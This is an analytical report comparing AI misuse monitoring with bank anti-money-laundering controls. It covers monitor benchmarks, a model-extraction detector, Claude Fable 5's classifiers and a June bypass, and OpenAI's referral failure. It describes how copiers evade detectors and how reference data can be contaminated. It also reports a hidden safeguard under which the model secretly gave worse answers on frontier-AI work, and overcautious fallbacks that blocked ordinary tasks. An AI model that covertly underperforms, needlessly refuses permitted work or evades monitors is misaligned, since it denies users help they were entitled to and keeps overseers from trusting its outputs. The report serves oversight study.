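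Pramod and colleagues count a first flag as well timed if it comes between the point when the agent first commits to something harmful and the point when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email asking employees for their passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and begins the last step of passing stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 is therefore well timed.

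On split tasks, the monitors that judged actions placed their first flag inside the window in only 33–50% of cases. Most failures were early flags, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early flag is disruptive if it shuts down an agent's work, but it may be useful if it prompts a closer look, and a bank would normally prefer such a flag to a late one.

The monitors also flagged many exchanges in which the agent refused to help. Most models flagged 28–48% of these exchanges even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, though the researchers had capped flags on harmless transcripts at 10%. They count these flags as errors because no harm followed. That makes sense for a system that blocks answers, but a team reviewing accounts may want to look at a user who asked for something dangerous and was refused.

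The 10% false-positive limit is far too high for live traffic. At that limit, one of the better monitors caught about 94% of split tasks. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, about 90% of its flags would be correct. If one real conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 100,000 flags per million conversations, of which about 94 would be correct. The benchmark is better for comparing monitors than for predicting how they would perform in live use.

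The transcripts are also open to doubt because a single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the results of their actions. AI models also labelled where most of the harm in split tasks began, and in a check on 40 transcripts, two different models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The median window was ten messages, so a small disagreement could change whether a flag counts as well timed.

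### Detecting model copying in batches of traffic

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. For example, someone can copy an AI model by sending it thousands of questions, each of which may be ordinary, and training a new model on the answers.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test batches of 1,500 queries at a time. Their detector turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the new batch with batches of past harmless traffic using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

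MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both batches contain the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.52, 0.50 and 0.45, the result is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.12. The researchers set the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, so the detector needs no examples of misuse, unlike a misuse classifier.

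The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches and every batch that came entirely from a copier. When copying made up 10% of a batch, or 150 queries, it detected 93.7% of batches, but at 5% it detected only 59%. It needs large batches because the mix of queries in a small batch varies so much by chance. In a test on part of the data with 5% copying, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

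A copier could choose queries that look more like normal traffic. In one simulated case, this cut detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%, so avoiding detection made the attack less useful, as it did with disguised answers. Liu and colleagues tested only two ways of choosing queries, and a more determined attacker might find a better compromise.

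Contaminated reference data may be the larger risk. When 1% of the supposedly harmless reference traffic came from copiers, detection at the 5% level fell by about half. When 5% of it came from copiers, the detector flagged 63% of harmless batches. If someone has been copying a service for months, its reference data could therefore misrepresent normal traffic, much as a launderer's past activity can raise a bank's limits. Normal traffic also changes, so the provider has to keep updating the reference data while keeping copiers' traffic out of it.

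### Messages, conversations and accounts

Banks face the same choice about how much activity to judge at once, and most units in AI traffic have a rough equivalent:

| AI service | Bank | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Transaction | A task spread over several messages |
| Conversation | Account | A task continued in a new conversation |
| User account | Client | A task shared among several user accounts |
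| Batch of traffic from many users | All transactions, as in the clustering studies | Who is responsible |

The comparison between banks and AI services is weakest for user accounts. A bank verifies its clients' identities, so it can usually tell which accounts belong to the same client. An AI provider that knows less about its users may mistake one person's accounts for those of several people.

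Classifying a larger unit, such as an account instead of a message, gives more context but usually a slower response. A classifier that reads each answer as the model writes it can stop the answer partway through. A detector that needs 1,500 queries can't act until it has them, and then someone has to find out which users caused the flag. This is a good reason to combine quick checks on messages with slower reviews of accounts.

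A false alarm rate measured per message also doesn't show how the alarms are spread across users. Suppose 10,000 users send a million messages and the provider wrongly flags 0.05% of them, or 500. If each flag falls on a different person, 5% of users are affected. If ten users who work on related topics get 50 flags each, only 0.1% of users are affected, but the service may be nearly useless to them. To distinguish these cases, a provider would need to publish the share of accounts flagged as well as the share of messages.

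### Real misuse and slow adaptation

It is tempting to use the live flag rate to estimate how much misuse there is. As before, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and q the share of traffic flagged, and let f be the share of harmless requests flagged. Then q = p × r + (1 − p) × f, which gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

If q is 0.05% and r is 90%, an f of 0.040% implies that about 11 requests in 100,000 are harmful, while an f of 0.049% implies about 1 in 100,000. A difference of less than a hundredth of a percentage point in f thus changes the estimate tenfold. Measuring f that precisely requires reading a great many live requests and deciding which are harmless. It is no easier to measure r, because recall on prepared jailbreaks may be quite different from recall on the requests real offenders send.

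Paid tests can't replace a long record of real use either, and in some ways they are harder on the classifiers than real use is. In Anthropic's public test, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real offender would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week of the test, whereas in normal operation it could fix a weakness and investigate users who kept triggering flags.

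In other ways the tests are easier to withstand than real misuse. Participants had a fixed set of questions and collected a prize by telling Anthropic what they had found. People with worse intentions can keep a successful method to themselves or share it with only a few others, and adjust it over months as the provider responds. The public system held for five days before it was broken, so a shorter test might have missed the failure.

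A provider could study how users slowly adapt to a classifier by running an old one in the background without updating it. If its flags fell over a year while newer classifiers and human reviewers kept finding as much misuse as before, users probably learned to avoid the behavior that the old one flags. The provider would first have to rule out an ordinary change in how people use the service, as with the Danish bank's data during the lockdown.

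## What AI providers' own records show

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some records of how their safeguards work in daily use. The records are less tidy than experiments, but they show how a provider responds when users complain about a classifier or get around it. The fullest record is about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, suspended three days later and brought back on 1 July.

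### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety disclosure, describes a two-stage system for detecting cyberattacks, with a probe followed by a stronger classifier, much like the one Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4.5. Staff trained the system on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated attackers, and gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents.

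The card's only figure resembling recall comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. The attempts followed the benchmark's standard set-up, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the safeguards catch attackers who disguise what they are doing. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often been working on the problem for a while.

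Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, calling the approach "deliberately more conservative". The company expected needless fallbacks to become rarer after launch.

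In its launch announcement, Anthropic stated that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. It published the figure on launch day, so the data must have come mostly from people with early access. The figure measures something different from the shares of traffic that Anthropic quotes elsewhere, because a session usually contains several requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would correspond to flags on about 0.26% of requests.

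How often users see flags depends on the work they do. A biologist would have seen them constantly, while a novelist might never have seen one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

### The bypass in June

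On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A bank would have had its customers' identity documents on file.

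Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which the classifiers normally blocked as a precaution, and that several weaker models could produce the same results. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

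The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle the next one. Anthropic was in the position of a bank writing a rule for a laundering pattern that the authorities have just published. It also gave no figure for the extra false alarms, which could be numerous because programmers use these models heavily. If 3 million of 10 million requests involve code and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.1% of those, it produces 3,000 more false flags.

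Anthropic presents the episode as evidence that the margin works, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches requests that are probably harmless and would need a much better method to reach the dangerous ones. That seems right for attacks that push the boundary back a little, but less convincing for attacks that disguise a dangerous request as a plainly innocent one, since these could bypass the margin. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it expected people to find narrower ones.

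It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft that Anthropic published when Fable 5 returned, reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

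The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the level is zero regardless of the others. One of Anthropic's examples is the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same discovery today would rate zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

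The June bypass would probably also rate zero by that standard, yet it took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. A common scale might have prevented the suspension. But Anthropic proposed the scale just after the suspension, and the company benefits from one that makes the incident look minor. The government might reasonably care that an outside team got past safeguards that were supposed to be the strongest available, a fact the first score leaves out.

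### Rewriting the biology rules

The biology classifier became more lenient while the cyber classifier became stricter. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution, the written list of what to block and allow. Staff described the harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

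Users can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, or get help with a biology course, with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic uses the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why such requests are hard to judge. Scientists developed the drug by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a request about the toxin could come from someone trying to cure people or to harm them.

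The new classifier lets through about 850 of every 1,000 requests that the original sent to a weaker model. If it still catches everything it is supposed to, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were false positives by Anthropic's current rules.

But some of the 850 could be requests that the new classifier should have caught. Anthropic writes that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring, but it gives no figure. A bank that wants to raise a threshold can first check whether any of the alerts it would lose warrant a report. Anthropic presumably ran a similar check, but without the result, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a decision to accept more risk.

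The speed of the change is more clearly a strength. Anthropic tightened one set of safeguards and loosened another within about two months of launch, whereas German banks usually review their monitoring systems once a year, according to Deloitte.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that Anthropic did not intend users to notice. According to the original system card, the model would, without telling the user, give worse answers to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Examples included designing AI chips and building the infrastructure to train large models. Willison (2026) quotes the card at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

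Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the prompt the model receives, retraining a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also promised in the card that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with deliberately limiting its help.

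The technical barrier was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a barrier would also hold back customers willing to break those terms.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because the affected traffic is so concentrated, the effect on some customers could be large. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%, which could still ruin a project.

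Researchers and developers objected within hours, several of them quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate risks to protect a monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that medical researchers would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

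Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow. Making the safeguard visible does not address this complaint.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after launch. It told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement. In it, Anthropic argued that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. It said that invisible safeguards can target fewer requests, so hiding them allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. But it now accepted that users should know which safeguards exist and why.

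The argument for keeping flags secret has some merit. Someone who sees a flag can reword the request and try again, so a visible classifier has to block a wide range of requests similar to the ones it is meant to stop. A hidden flag doesn't give users this feedback, so the classifier can leave more of the harmless ones alone. Formal models of secrecy also include cases where hiding a rule reduces mistakes.

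However, the people Anthropic most wanted to hinder were probably the most likely to notice the safeguard. A rival laboratory could give the same task to Fable 5 and another model and compare the results, especially after reading about the safeguard in the system card. A graduate student would be more likely to trust the answer and spend a week looking for the mistake elsewhere. No one outside Anthropic could have checked that there were "very few false positives", because people who don't know they have been flagged can't complain. Although banks keep their suspicious activity reports secret, they don't deliberately carry out a customer's instructions badly while hiding that from the customer.

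A hidden safeguard would also have lowered Fable 5's test scores without explanation, and evaluators might have concluded that the model was bad at the task. When Fable 5 visibly hands a question to Opus 4.8, evaluators can count the fallbacks and report them.

Flagged requests now go openly to an Opus model, and software that connects directly to Fable 5 receives a reason for the refusal. Consistent with Anthropic's own reasoning, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Outsiders can't tell whether false positives increased. Anthropic dropped the 0.03% estimate from its revised description of the safeguard and now says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

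Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Instead, the company has extended it, and Opus 5.5 now has similar classifiers.

### What Anthropic discloses about its rules

Anthropic publishes more about its cyber rules than most banks publish about their monitoring. The post that contains the severity scale also divides requests into four categories:

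| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
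| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic also lists related topics that these classifiers don't cover, such as cheating in games and scams without malware, although other classifiers may block some of them. A programmer can therefore check whether a refusal was intended and report it if it was an error, such as when Fable 5 refuses to debug a program.

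The lists are less helpful for requests near the boundary of what is allowed. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find the rest. Users generally won't know which kind a vulnerability is until they have found it. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a request that is off limits one month could be acceptable the next.

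Anthropic doesn't publish the scores at which its classifiers fire. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is reducing needless blocks partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but it doesn't list these signals. They might include an account's age or earlier flags, but that is a guess. Two people could send identical requests and get different treatment without either knowing why, much like two bank customers with different risk profiles.

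Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this. If it disclosed that a certain payment method made an account look trustworthy, people planning misuse would start paying that way. The case for secrecy is weaker for signals that are hard to fake, such as years of ordinary use, so Anthropic could disclose those and withhold the others.

Anthropic's billing rules give some information about its classifiers' error rates. If a classifier stops a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic still charges for it when the subject is biology, the development of frontier models, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). It does not charge for blocked cyber requests. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the categories it charges for had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The false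 positive rate for cyber requests is therefore evidently higher, though Anthropic gives no figures for any category.

Charging for blocked requests makes probing more expensive, which is consistent with the formal models, but not by much. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, and someone could test 10,000 versions of it for $100. The charge matters more for attacks hidden in very long requests, which might cost several dollars each. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked pays the same rate as an attacker.

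### Verified access

Many high-risk requests are for work that security professionals normally do. According to Anthropic, the legitimate requests differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and who has authorised it. A classifier can rarely determine this from the request, because anyone can claim to have permission. Banks have the same difficulty with large cash withdrawals, and they deal with it by collecting information about customers in advance.

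Anthropic's verification programmes do a similar job. Members of the Cyber Verification Program can use Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for their own research and development, with safeguards that allow more biology work. Mythos 5 is effectively the top tier, and only a small group of partners can use it.

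Unlike banks, which check every customer who opens an account, these programmes check only users who ask for more access. This spares most users the paperwork and concentrates the checking on the people who could do the most damage. But Anthropic may know very little about everyone else, as the suspension in June showed. Independent biologists may also be unable to get more access, since the life sciences programme is for organisations.

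Anthropic has started asking some ordinary users for identification too. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of a help page, shows that by April 2026 the company was introducing identity checks "for a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. Its stated reasons included preventing abuse and complying with the law.

Verifying a customer's identity doesn't stop someone else from misusing the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole the access keys that businesses use to connect to AI services, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account holder could have passed any identity check. Banks face the same problem when a launderer takes over an honest customer's account. In both cases, the remedy is to keep watching verified customers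 for behaviour that doesn't fit them.

Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for business customers, partly because it needs these records to detect attacks spread over many requests. This gives it some of the records that the Bank Secrecy Act gives American investigators, but Anthropic set the rule itself and can change it.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has published its account bans every six months, and the latest figures are far higher than the earlier ones:

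| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic publishes these totals without explaining the increase or breaking the bans down by cause. More people may have misused Claude, or the company may have become better at detecting misuse. It may also have removed large numbers of fake accounts, in which case the higher total would be weak evidence of more dangerous requests.

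Anthropic also changed how it describes the bans. The page for early 2025 refers only to violations of the usage policy. Anthropic later added violations of its terms of service and supported regions policy, so a ban can mean only that someone used Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. It's unclear whether the earlier counts included such cases.

Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so the success rate of appeals isn't the share of all bans that were mistaken. The 42,000 overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in early 2026. If everyone had appealed and succeeded at the same rate, about 1.2 million bans would have been overturned. The number of mistaken bans is probably between these two figures, since honest users have more reason to appeal than people who opened hundreds of fake accounts. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody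 appealed.

The same pages show that a simple fixed rule can still contribute a lot. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. It attributes 12,614 of these, or 84%, to hash-matching and 2,018 to a learned classifier for new material. Hash-matching can't detect new material, but it is very effective for known files, and reviewers can easily see why it flagged one.

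### The account that OpenAI did not refer to the police

In February 2026 a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. Police alleged that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

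O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's minister for AI in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers decided that it broke the rules, and OpenAI closed it. They also considered referring it to the police, but found no sign of "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral at the time.

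So the detection worked, but the decision about what to do next failed, at least in hindsight. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome. The case resembles the four bunq files in which the bank had the warning signs but did not follow them up, except that bunq had a legal duty to act and OpenAI was applying its own policy.

Al-Sibai reported in 2025 that many people were angry to learn that OpenAI reviewed conversations and might pass threats to the police. OpenAI's rule then was that it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After Tumbler Ridge, people complained instead that OpenAI had referred too few cases.

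Some of the changes to the rule came before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months earlier, and that its criteria had become more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider a referral. Under the newer rules, OpenAI would have reported the account. After meeting Canadian ministers, the company promised to set up direct contact with Canadian police, keep revising its criteria and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. By April, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, which is a firmer commitment than "may refer".

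With a lower threshold, a provider will report more dangerous people to the police, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a provider bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users later attack someone. Reporting all 5,000 would include the five, but the police would have to investigate 1,000 people for each attacker. Reporting only the 50 most explicit might miss four of the five. OpenAI didn't state in its letter how many accounts it refers to the police or how many more the new criteria would add, so outsiders can't judge whether the balance it has struck is sensible.

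The letter also disclosed that the perpetrator had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. A ban therefore doesn't guarantee that a person has stopped using the service. It can also stop the provider from monitoring someone it was right to worry about, which is one reason police sometimes ask banks to leave a suspicious account open.

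### What providers choose to report

Both companies also publish case studies of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, describes how the company banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. Activity on the account revealed a large covert influence operation. The report notes that such operators may use several AI models at different stages, so each provider may see only part of an operation. Banks have the same problem when a launderer spreads deposits over several of them.

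These cases can't be used to estimate how common misuse is, because Anthropic describes the ones in its September 2026 report as "the most notable and novel" rather than typical. They are better evidence of how offenders adapt to detection. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security software had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if it had. The agents were evading other companies' detectors, not Anthropic's classifiers, but the case shows that some offenders already automate the process of revising their methods after being detected. Anthropic also says that sophisticated groups continuously test its own safeguards.

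The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, an attempt at distillation. The stricter safeguards may deter people, but there are other possible explanations. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those nine months, cheaper models may have been good enough for most criminals, and the investigators could include only what they had detected.

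A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August shows how a gap in monitoring can go unnoticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the lack of flags seemed to mean that there were no problems.

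Anthropic then used one of its models to screen everything the contractors and its own staff had written on these platforms. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

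This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less reassuring about the exercises. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a role in such exercises would have been enough. That person's transcripts would have looked like everyone else's. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. The model that did the first reading may also have missed some transcripts.

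Anthropic found and investigated the gap, published the result, and corrected an earlier risk report that had overlooked these platforms. It also wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Bank supervisors look for such gaps by reviewing files that the bank did not choose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so as of August, according to The Next Web.
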